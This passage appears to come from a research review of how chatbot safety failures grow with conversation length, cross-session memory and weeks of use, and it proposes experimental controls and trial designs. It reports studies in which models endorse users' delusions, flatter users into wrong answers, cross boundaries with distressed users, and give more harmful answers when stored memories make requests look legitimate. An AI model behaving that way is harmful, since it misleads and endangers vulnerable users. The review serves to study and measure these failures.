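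Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models perform worse over several turns because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack ability. They report a method that greatly reduces this decline. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to information given gradually as they would if they had it all at once, which brought them to 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. A decline over several turns can therefore reflect how a company trained its model.

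### Controls that tell the explanations apart

Each of these explanations predicts that a different change to the history will bring the failure rate down.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | Replaces the history with harmless conversation of equal length | Length itself | The test message arrives as an abrupt change of subject |
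| Shuffled history | Keeps every turn but puts them in random order | Gradual build-up | The conversation no longer makes sense |
| Replaced assistant turns | Keeps the user's messages but rewrites the chatbot's replies | Copying earlier replies | A real user would have reacted differently to the new replies |
| Same final message | Puts one test message after histories of every length | Severity of the latest message | The history can still become more severe |
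| Matched conversation | Keeps the length and distress but removes the risky theme | The theme | The two versions may differ in other ways too |

Neutral filler should match the original conversation in tokens as well as turns, because 50 short turns and 50 long ones put different demands on the model. If a researcher replaces the whole history with filler and the failures disappear, anything in that history could have caused them. If the researcher instead keeps the worrying turns and adds filler around them, a rise in failures suggests that the cause is either the added length or the worrying turns being further back in the conversation.

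Shuffling works best when each user message moves together with its reply, so that the model sees the same exchanges in a different order. If the failure rate stays the same, the order in which the user's beliefs developed probably matters little. If the rate falls, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be reacting to the incoherence of the shuffled text.

Replacing the chatbot's replies is particularly useful for conversations about delusions. A researcher could rewrite every reply that endorsed the user's belief to be kind but noncommittal, then send the same final message. If the model failed at turn 200 of the original conversation but responds safely at turn 200 of the edited one, the failure came from the earlier replies rather than the conversation's length.

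### Conversations of equal length with different results

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, made the most thorough use of matched conversations. They generated 4,200 16-turn conversations between six models and a simulated user, using 30 invented characters based on 40 reported cases. Each character appeared in two versions that began with the same harmless turns. In both, the user became increasingly distressed and finally spoke of self-harm, suicide or harming others. In only one did the user also hold a delusion, such as a belief in a sentient AI or a divine mission.

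Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and the three smaller models in between 53% and 61%. In conversations without the delusion, all six models were below 6% on the same measure. Since the conversations were equally long and the distress was similar, the delusional theme best explains the difference.

The theme also affected whether models suggested outside help. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B suggested it at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the user's distress before replying, the models recognised it about equally often in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B suggested help more often when the user was delusional. Nicholls and colleagues similarly found that models responded in opposite ways to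 Lee's history.

Aquilina and colleagues also varied how quickly the distress grew. Some users spent four turns in each of four stages, while others had a long period of mild or moderate distress. The pace had no detectable effect on average. However, every conversation had 16 turns and ended with four turns about harm, so this comparison doesn't show whether total length matters.

A run of replies that accepted the user's premise was a better predictor of failure. In the delusional conversations, longer runs were correlated with fewer suggestions of help (r = −0.44), while in the others they were correlated with slightly more (r = +0.26). The researchers suggest that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the model to intervene later. That is plausible, but a model that is generally bad at handling delusions would also produce both long runs and few suggestions. Replaying the same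 conversations with the accepting replies rewritten would help distinguish between these explanations.

Who the chatbot is talking to matters too. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the Reddit posts of two groups. Members of the first group had each posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia and feelings of unreality, while members of the comparison group had no posts in mental health communities. Each simulated user talked to GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model for 34 turns, and a classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for language related to delusions.

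| Model | Change per turn, delusion-related posters | Change per turn, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.012 |

With the same model and the same number of turns, scores rose over the conversation in one group and fell in the other. Pooling the two groups would hide both trends. When the researchers gave the model the user's latest score before each reply, the first group's scores fell over the conversation instead of rising.

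The rise cannot be a straight line, though. GPT-5's conversations with the first group had an average score of 0.75, and a line with that average and slope would pass the maximum of 1 before turn 34. The classifier may also partly detect topics popular in those Reddit communities. The researchers adapted some of the comparison conversations from existing chatbot logs, so the groups may differ in more than the type of user.

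A user's tactics can change when a chatbot fails without changing how often it fails. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3. They checked whether the models broke boundaries, such as by promising that everything would be fine or taking on the role of a therapist. In one version, the patient followed a planned escalation whatever the model wrote. In the other, the patient adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of weakness.

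The models broke a boundary in 87.3% of the planned conversations and 88% of the adaptive ones, but the first breach came at turn 9.21 on average in the planned conversations and at turn 4.64 in the adaptive ones. The timing in the planned conversations partly reflects the plan itself. For one simulated patient, for example, the plan called for six opening turns about café work, tips and a roommate. A limit of eight turns would have prevented many of the failures in the planned conversations and far fewer in the adaptive ones, so a claim that a model is safe for eight turns means little unless it also describes the user.

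### Crossing length with content

To separate length from content, researchers should vary both in the same experiment, a factorial design. The simplest version has four conversation histories: 10 neutral turns, 200 neutral turns, 10 risky turns and 200 risky turns. The same test message follows each. The table shows failure rates such an experiment could produce.

| 10 neutral | 200 neutral | 10 risky | 200 risky | Interpretation |
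|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | No sign that either matters for this message |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 25% | Length matters, whatever the content |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | Content matters, and ten turns of it are enough |
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Length and content each add to the risk |
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 40% | Length matters only when the content is risky |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 12% | A longer risky history makes the model safer |

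The interaction measures how much the effect of length depends on the content:

interaction = (200 risky − 10 risky) − (200 neutral − 10 neutral)

The interaction is zero in the fourth row, because length adds 10 points with either kind of content. It is 25 points in the fifth row. In the last row it is −18 points, as might happen with the models that became more protective of Lee.

The result in the fifth row could be due to the conversation's length or to the amount of risky material, because 200 risky turns contain 20 times as much of it as ten. To separate the two, researchers need a history with ten risky turns spread among 190 neutral ones. If its failure rate is close to 40%, a long conversation is dangerous even when only a little of it is risky. If the rate stays near 15%, the amount of risky material matters, and a count of risky turns would measure exposure better than a count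 of all turns. Researchers should also test histories with the ten risky turns grouped at the start or the end, since a model may respond differently to a warning sign from 190 turns ago than to a recent one.

Another version of the 200 risky turns could keep the user's messages but replace the chatbot's bad replies with good ones. If the failure rate then drops from 40% to 15%, the chatbot's earlier replies explain the rise. If it stays at 40%, the rise must come from the user's messages or from the combination of length and theme.

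To detect an interaction of 11 percentage points with 80% power, researchers need about 570 independent replies for each of the four histories, or nearly 2,300 in all. A simple comparison of two lengths needs about half as many per history. Researchers should also publish the failure rate for every history, because an interaction can depend on whether failure rates are compared as ratios or as differences. If length raises failures from 1% to 2% in neutral conversations and from 10% to 20% in risky ones, the risk doubles in both, but the increase in percentage points is ten times as large in the risky ones.

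## Testing memory between sessions

The tests described so far put the whole earlier conversation into one context. If a chatbot has no memory, opening a new chat clears that context and ends any drift. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now carry information from one chat into the next, so a test that starts with an empty context misses the exposure from earlier chats.

### How products carry information forward

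| Mechanism | What reaches the new chat | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Short statements about the user, such as a diet or a diagnosis | Until the user or the product changes or deletes them |
| Chat summaries | Dated notes on recent conversations | Until notes on newer chats displace them |
| Search over old chats | Passages related to the new message | As long as the product keeps the old chats |
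| Custom instructions | The user's own text about how the chatbot should behave | Until the user edits it |

All four reach the model as text. Chatbots usually place stored facts in the system prompt, as Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues explain in *PersistBench* (2026). These facts often form a flat list, which makes every fact available whether or not it is relevant, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

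Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from the donated ChatGPT histories of 80 people and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. Psychological information, such as a fear of failure, appeared in 52% of the memories, and 35% of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. In conversations that produced any memories, ChatGPT saved about one for every 11 turns. At that rate, a conversation of 200 turns would leave about 18 short notes in memory.

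### A simple model of carry-over

A simple formula shows how exposure could build up across sessions:

E(n) = m + ρ × E(n−1)

E(n) is the effective exposure in session n, m is the number of new messages per session, and ρ (rho) is the carry-over, the share of the previous session's effective exposure that still counts. If ρ is below 1, E(n) levels off at m / (1 − ρ). The table shows the result for 40 messages, or about 20 turns, per session.

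| Carry-over (ρ) | Session 1 | Session 5 | Session 10 | Session 30 | Steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 78 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 164 | 261 | 383 | 400 |

With a carry-over of 0.9, someone who never exchanges more than 40 messages in one session eventually has the effective exposure of a 400-message conversation. The formula works like the recency weights for older use, but counts sessions instead of days.

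Researchers have to measure the carry-over, ρ, and it may differ between outcomes. A saved note that the user hates being contradicted could encourage flattery for months, while a tense exchange may have no effect on the next chat. The chatbot and the user also have separate carry-overs. Turning memory off sets the chatbot's to zero, but the user still remembers earlier conversations.

A constant ρ also assumes that exposure fades gradually, but product memory keeps a saved fact in full until someone deletes it and loses everything else at once. If everything stayed (ρ = 1), exposure would grow by 40 messages per session without limit. In practice, memory has a maximum size. For *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built a memory system based on accounts of commercial ones, and it could add at most 6,144 tokens to the context. Once that space is full, further sessions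 change the information about the user that the model gets from memory without increasing the amount.

Real conversations can be used to estimate how influence fades. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted chat logs with a model in which delusional messages from the user and the chatbot each made the other's more likely, with an effect that decayed. Leaving out the chatbot's influence on the user made the fit much worse (a likelihood ratio statistic of about 2,988). This supports influence in both directions, although something else, such as a change of subject, could have affected both sides. The same approach could estimate how much influence carries over between sessions.

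### Flattery and false beliefs

The student study by Jain and colleagues also tested memory. A language model condensed each student's two-week conversation into a profile. Five models then gave advice on the same personal conflicts as before, using the profile instead of the full conversation.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
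|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the five models, a profile summarising a conversation had a much larger effect than the conversation itself. This may be because the profile concentrates the personal details. Jain and colleagues favour another explanation, that the prompt containing the profile included an instruction to personalise the answer.

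Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found evidence for both explanations. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine and morality that have accepted answers, they simulated a conversation of up to four turns in which the user expressed a misconception. The tested model then answered the question with either the full conversation in its context or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history.

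| What the model received | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

When the two were varied separately on science questions, using extracted notes multiplied sycophancy by 2.38 on average, and using the memory prompt multiplied it by 1.84.

Mem0's notes for a moral question averaged only 47 tokens but had a strong effect, so the number of tokens in the context is a poor guide to the effect's strength once memory is involved. The notes were so influential partly because they recorded the user's belief and left out the chatbot's corrections. With Mem0, sycophancy on moral questions was 43.7% when the chatbot had supported the user's misconception and 42.1% when it had argued against it. It fell to 6.9% only when the user had admitted the mistake.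 A user who resists correction for 100 turns could therefore leave a note that contains the belief but none of the chatbot's objections.

These conversations were short and artificial. The much smaller effect on science questions suggests that memory matters most when a model can treat the answer as a matter of opinion. A model may also treat a stored moral view as a sign of how the user wants moral questions answered.

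PersistBench reports far higher failure rates. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 4 to 16 memories, followed by a question whose answer should not depend on the user's beliefs. The median model went along with the stored beliefs in 97.8% of cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, did so in 59%. But the researchers had used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any of three replies was sycophantic. The figures show that the weakness is widespread, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter it. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so memory contributed to them.

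They also put some of the questions at the end of longer conversations, including ones on unrelated subjects. The failure rate stayed close to that of the single-message test. In this benchmark, at least, extra turns did not weaken the effect of the memories.

### Unsafe replies and the number of memories

Harmless memories can also make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models memories from the everyday conversations of ten fictional users, then sent harmful requests from existing safety tests. Memory raised the share of requests to which GPT-4o gave harmful answers from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system. The researchers suggest that personal background makes a harmful request look legitimate. In one of their examples, a user's interest in hiking leads the model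 to treat a dangerous question about fire as one about campfires.

They also varied how many memories the system retrieved for each request, which is close to a dose-response test. The table shows the share of harmful answers from GPT-4o-mini with two memory systems. For one of those systems, it also shows the share in two of the eight categories.

| Memories retrieved | All requests, MemOS | All requests, LDAgent | Self-harm, LDAgent | Abuse, LDAgent |
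|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 16.0% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 26.4% | 25.1% | 15.5% | 48.6% |
| 3 | 28.7% | 28.1% | 20.3% | 48.5% |
| 5 | 29.4% | 30.2% | 25.4% | 47.3% |
| 10 | 31.9% | 31.2% | 27.4% | 47.2% |

The overall rate of unsafe replies rises with every step, but with LDAgent the last five memories add only one percentage point, possibly because the system has already retrieved the most relevant ones. With ten memories, harmful answers about self-harm are far more common than with none, while those about abuse are slightly less common. A single dose-response curve for "unsafe replies" would hide this difference between categories.

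When the researchers added conversations about a theme such as depression or money trouble to a model's memory, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. The effect of memory also varied between users. When requests were adapted to each user's life, memory raised Qwen3-235B's average rate of harmful answers from 15.8% to 37.1% for "Deborah", who had lost people close to her, and from 6.6% to 13.9% for "Evan", whose conversations were mostly about daily routine.

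A warning not to use personal details to justify unsafe requests lowered the rate for GPT-4o-mini with MemOS from 28.7% to 19.6%. That is below the 23.1% without memory, so the warning probably made the model more cautious in general as well as countering the effect of the memories.

### When memory helps

A chatbot with no memory between sessions has no record that the person asking about sleeping pills mentioned suicide last week. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to supply such information, and several experiments suggest that background about the user can make replies safer. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) added one, three or five facts about the user to requests for health and financial advice. For highly vulnerable users, the average safety score rose from 3 to almost 4 on a seven-point scale. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested eight models that process images as well as text,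 and all scored higher on five aspects of safety when given the user's background. One of those aspects was personalisation, which is hard to achieve without background, so part of the gain was built into the scoring.

In both experiments, researchers chose which facts to give the model. A real product must first save the right fact and then use it well. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes how this could go wrong in mental health support. An old note about anxiety might lead a model to overlook new symptoms, such as sleeping little without feeling tired. Or the model might recall past reassurance and play down a condition that is getting worse.

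Min and colleagues simulated 60 sessions per user, with a mental health crisis at session 30, using personas based on the chat histories of 22 real people. Clearly bad advice appeared in only about 2% of sessions. But when the user did not raise the crisis again, the assistant left out support that clinicians expected, such as following up or planning next steps, in 59% of the cases about suicidal thoughts and 83% of those about anxiety. These figures fell to 31% and 67% when the user did return to the subject. The assistant had memory in every version of the simulation, and the crisis always came at session 30, so the study cannot show whether memory helped or whether the number of sessions mattered.

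Filtering memories involves a trade-off. When Pulipaka and colleagues allowed only memories closely related to the question, sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but the share of cases in which the models failed to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. The strictest filter would score best on a test that measures only harm, even though it might also remove a note about the user's suicidal thoughts last week.

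### The chat app and the bare model

Most of these experiments reached the model through an API, which lets researchers send it text directly. Ordinary users use an app, which may add instructions, filters and memory. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference the app makes. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in ChatGPT, where research assistants pasted in each message by hand. A simulated user raised conspiracy theories, signs of mania and similar subjects. Two people graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as referring the user to help. The table gives the average score per reply, with each instance of a behaviour weighted from 1 to 3 by strength.

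| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Protective | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help (part of protective) | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much better in the app than through the API. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app, but that difference could easily be due to chance because there were only 14 conversations per version. OpenAI describes the API versions as matching the models in ChatGPT, so an API test can be misleading about the app even when it uses the right model name.

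The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o also depended on conversation length. The app version escalated and reinforced delusions much less at first, but after turn 15 the two were about equally bad. One grader noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help in the first five turns and began to escalate rapidly around turn 7. A five-turn comparison would have made the app look safer than it was later in the conversation.

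Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next. This turned memory off, and they note that they could not test its influence, though they suspect that memory makes delusions worse. Their results therefore describe a user's first conversation better than the hundredth. Adding a memory effect measured through an API cannot correct these results, because the app's other features may strengthen or weaken that effect. The most direct solution is to test the app itself with memory on and off.

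The versions with and without memory should be tested at the same time. A test of GPT-5 through the API in August 2025 found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated it in October, the ratio was roughly reversed. A team that tested without memory in August and with memory in October might have credited memory with the improvement.

### A protocol for testing memory

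A basic experiment varies whether memory is on and how many sessions came before, for example 0, 1, 5 or 20. The user's messages in those sessions follow the same script in every condition. The researcher then opens a new chat, sends a fixed test message, such as one that hints at suicidal thoughts, and scores the reply. The effect of what the product has stored after n sessions is

(on, n sessions − on, 0 sessions) − (off, n sessions − off, 0 sessions)

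Suppose the failure rate with memory on rises from 14% with no earlier sessions to 30% after 20, but stays at 10% with memory off. After 20 sessions, the stored content accounts for 16 points of the 20-point difference. Switching memory on accounts for the other 4, perhaps because this also adds an instruction to personalise replies. With memory off, earlier sessions should make no difference. If they do, either information is reaching the new chat in some other way or the company changed the model during the test.

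A test message can end up in memory, so each one needs a fresh copy of the history. Researchers can copy the contents of an open-source memory system, but they usually can't copy a ChatGPT account, and temporary chats would bypass the memory they want to test. With ten scripts, four session counts, and memory on or off, they would need 80 accounts. A home-made memory system is cheaper but may produce different results. In Bensal and colleagues' test, three commercial memory systems produced rates from 18% to 41% with the same model.

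Testers should prepare both harmless and risky versions of the earlier sessions. Another useful test spreads ten warning signs over ten sessions and compares the result with ten signs in one chat, as in Mitchell and colleagues' hypothetical example. If the model responds well to the single chat but not to the ten sessions, its memory is not preserving the pattern.

Before sending the test message, researchers should record what the product has stored. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether a user's claim gets into lasting memory, while *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model ignores, limits, updates or uses the memories it retrieves. If the product saved nothing relevant, a safe reply does not show that the model handles memories well.

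To measure fading, researchers can leave a gap before the test message. Stored text does not decay during an idle month, but newer chats may displace it, so they should test idle days and intervening neutral sessions separately. Suppose the failure rate is 10% without any risky history, 30% straight after one and 20% after five neutral sessions. Half of the 20-point effect remains, so if the effect is proportional to exposure,

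ρ = (10 / 20)^(1/5) ≈ 0.87

With 300 independent replies per condition, the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from about 0.78 to 0.97. At 40 messages per session, the steady state could be from about 180 to 1,400 messages. Researchers would need far more replies, or several gaps of different lengths, before using this estimate to compare users.

The last step is to delete the memory and send the same message again. If the failure rate returns to its level without history, the stored information was the cause. If it doesn't, the product may still be searching old chats, so researchers should delete the saved facts first and then the chats, testing after each. They can also copy the saved facts into a new account. If the bad replies appear there too, the saved facts alone can produce them.

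Deleting a chatbot's memory doesn't reset its user, who may still believe what it told them last month. To learn how much memory adds to the effect on people, researchers need a trial in which some participants use a chatbot with access to their earlier chats and others use one without that access.

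## Trials with people over several weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which about 1,000 British adults talked to a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and another 1,000 talked to one that started afresh each time. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, participants gave it 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory had no significant effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their mental health, and it made them see the chatbot as only slightly more of a friend (3 points out of 100).

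People were assigned at random to the chatbot with memory or the one without, so the two groups should have been alike at the start, and any later difference between them is probably an effect of memory. Researchers can draw this kind of conclusion only about what they randomised, which in a chatbot trial can be the chatbot's behaviour, the topic or the amount of use. To find out whether longer use has a larger effect, they have to randomise the amount of use, which they have rarely done.

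### Five levels of warmth

Kirk and colleagues also randomised the topic and the chatbot's warmth. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half debated UK policy. Warmth here means relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. To control it, the researchers found a direction v in the model's activations, much like the assistant axis, and added a multiple of it at one layer:

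h ← h + λ × v

Kirk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B at five levels, from λ = −1 (cold and formal) to λ = +1 (very warm), with about 400 people at each. At λ = 0, the model behaved as usual. They chose steering partly because users can talk a chatbot out of its written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, models with only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point warmth scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

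The paper calls λ a dose, but λ measures intensity. All participants had the same schedule of one 5-to-10-minute conversation each weekday. The table compares the two warm levels with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Stable |
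| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell, and fell faster with warmer models |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose, and rose faster with warmer models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

People found the warm models less engaging as the weeks passed, but felt increasingly sad at the end of each week's conversations. The paper calls this sadness separation distress. People gradually found the cold models more engaging.

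Most of these effects peaked at λ = 0.5 and were weaker at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort that almost-human robots can cause. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a warmth of about 0.28, not far below the peak. Warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic, so sycophancy may explain some of the apparent effects of warmth.

To study change over time, the researchers fitted regressions that, in simplified form, look like this:

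outcome = a + f(λ) + b × t + c × (λ × t)

Here f(λ) is the curve for warmth, t is the week or session, b is the change over time at λ = 0, and c is how much faster the outcome changes as warmth increases. The estimate of c rests on random assignment, but the estimate of b does not, because everyone went through the same weeks. Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week, but mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. An extra week of use might have had little effect if they had expected to keep it. The estimate of c for distress was 0.61 points a week and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

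The researchers also fitted a trend to each person's ratings. In 23.0% of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose, a pattern the paper treats as a sign of dependency. It was more common with the warm models:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with warm models − risk with cold models) = 23

For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. The number fell to 11 when warm models on emotional topics were compared with cold models on political ones. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in distress were enough to count, and the jump in distress in the last week pushed more people into the category. The evidence for the figure of 23 is borderline (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test). The pattern is not a diagnosis, and someone could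 show it without any trouble in daily life.

After four weeks, warmth had made no difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health, which covered loneliness and social contact. An SD, or standard deviation, measures how much people's scores vary, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 SD small. The narrow interval makes a sizeable average effect unlikely at this level of use. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (−0.06 SD).

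A second study used the same design with 1,506 people who had only one session with the chatbot. The odds that someone chose to say goodbye to the chatbot were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session. But the two groups had joined separate studies, and people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday may have been keener on it from the start. One session also counts as exposure. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a single 20-minute conversation.

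The effects of warmth within each study are a better basis for comparison, since the researchers randomised warmth in both. Warm models raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points after a month of use, but had no significant effect (1.3 points) in the single-session study. This suggests that repetition matters, but the effect of one session may also have faded, because the single-session group answered after a month without the chatbot, while the month-long group answered on the last day of use.

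### More use and worse outcomes in the MIT and OpenAI trial

In their four-week ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues randomised people to nine groups, combining three modes of conversation (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or free choice). The assigned topics changed what people talked about. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which uses data from the same trial, emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations in the personal group, 9.6% in the free-choice group and almost none in the impersonal group.

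In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported several differences between groups, including slightly greater loneliness among people assigned to personal topics. Their updated abstract reports no significant effects of any assigned condition, so the earlier differences are no longer good evidence that topic matters. Greater voluntary use was still associated with worse outcomes, whatever the assigned group.

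Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, object that the causation could run the other way, with lonelier people choosing to use the chatbot more. They add that the effects were very small, and that an average of about five minutes of use a day is an implausible cause of loneliness.

One of their statistical arguments is wrong, though. They imagine a heavy user whose loneliness score falls from the maximum of 32 to 22, and argue that the regression would associate heavy use with loneliness because 22 is still high. But the regression adjusts for the starting score, with a coefficient of 0.877. If the average participant started and finished at 16, the regression would predict a final score of about 30 for someone who started at 32 (16 + 0.877 × 16). This user finished eight points below that, which would count as evidence that heavy use reduces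 loneliness.

Their main objection still holds, because adjusting for the first day's score does not account for what happens later. Someone who loses a job in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. They recommend randomising how long people use the chatbot.

Ophir and colleagues consider the trial's main finding to be that participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the start. But all nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether loneliness would have fallen without it.

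### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, each lasting 7 to 20 turns. The dilemmas involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where easy agreement could do harm.

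People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) among those who used the flattering chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 SD) but spent no less time with other people. Flattery had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt understood by others.

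The change in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and then persisted, so the later sessions seem to have added little. In a separate experiment, flattery in a single conversation made people expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them (0.18 SD). The two experiments measured different outcomes, so their similar effect sizes are not evidence that one conversation has as much effect as twelve.

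Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew fastest in the flattered group. The chatbot had no memory and began every conversation with an empty context, so the growth must come from the participants rather than from drift or product memory.

The group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so it can't be used as a comparison for outcomes that the other groups reported weekly, such as social satisfaction. It is therefore unclear whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it.

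### Trials that assigned some use or none

Two trials randomised the amount of use, but each compared only two levels. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger, and the effects Ibrahim and colleagues found were half that size.

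Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their social lives. But the study did not randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so a third factor could explain both the perception and the reported impact.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for new conversations, which would reveal use on a phone.

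| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 SD |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Social support | +0.10 SD |
| Emotional state, wider wellbeing and working time | No significant change |

This is the most direct evidence so far that the amount of use affects loneliness. The effect may have little to do with harmful replies, because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. In open-ended answers, 7.7% of the abstaining group described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If the chatbot increases loneliness by replacing such requests, testing its replies would not reveal this.

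The results do not show that harm rises with daily minutes. If it did, people who used AI for longer each day should have benefited more from abstaining, because they gave up more, but the estimated difference was almost exactly zero. The margin of error was about 0.09 SD either way, nearly as large as the main effect, so a moderate trend is still possible. Abstaining helped people more if they had held an account longer. This may mean that reliance builds up over months or years, but early adopters may also differ from newer users in other ways.

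Participants also knew what the researchers had taken away, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. Mixed results from studies of social media breaks are another reason for caution. The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) describes three reviews of experiments in which people cut down on social media or stopped using it. Two reviews, covering 27 and 10 experiments, found no effect on average, and a third, covering 32, found a small benefit.

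### How to randomise the amount of use

The five trials involved fairly little chatbot use. The hours in the table are estimates from the length and number of sessions.

| Trial | What the researchers randomised | Chatbot use per person |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | 2–3 hours over four weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | About 2.5 hours over four weeks |
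| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | 84–240 turns over three weeks, or none |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | At least 3.5 hours over three weeks, or none |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | None for two weeks, or normal use after one day |

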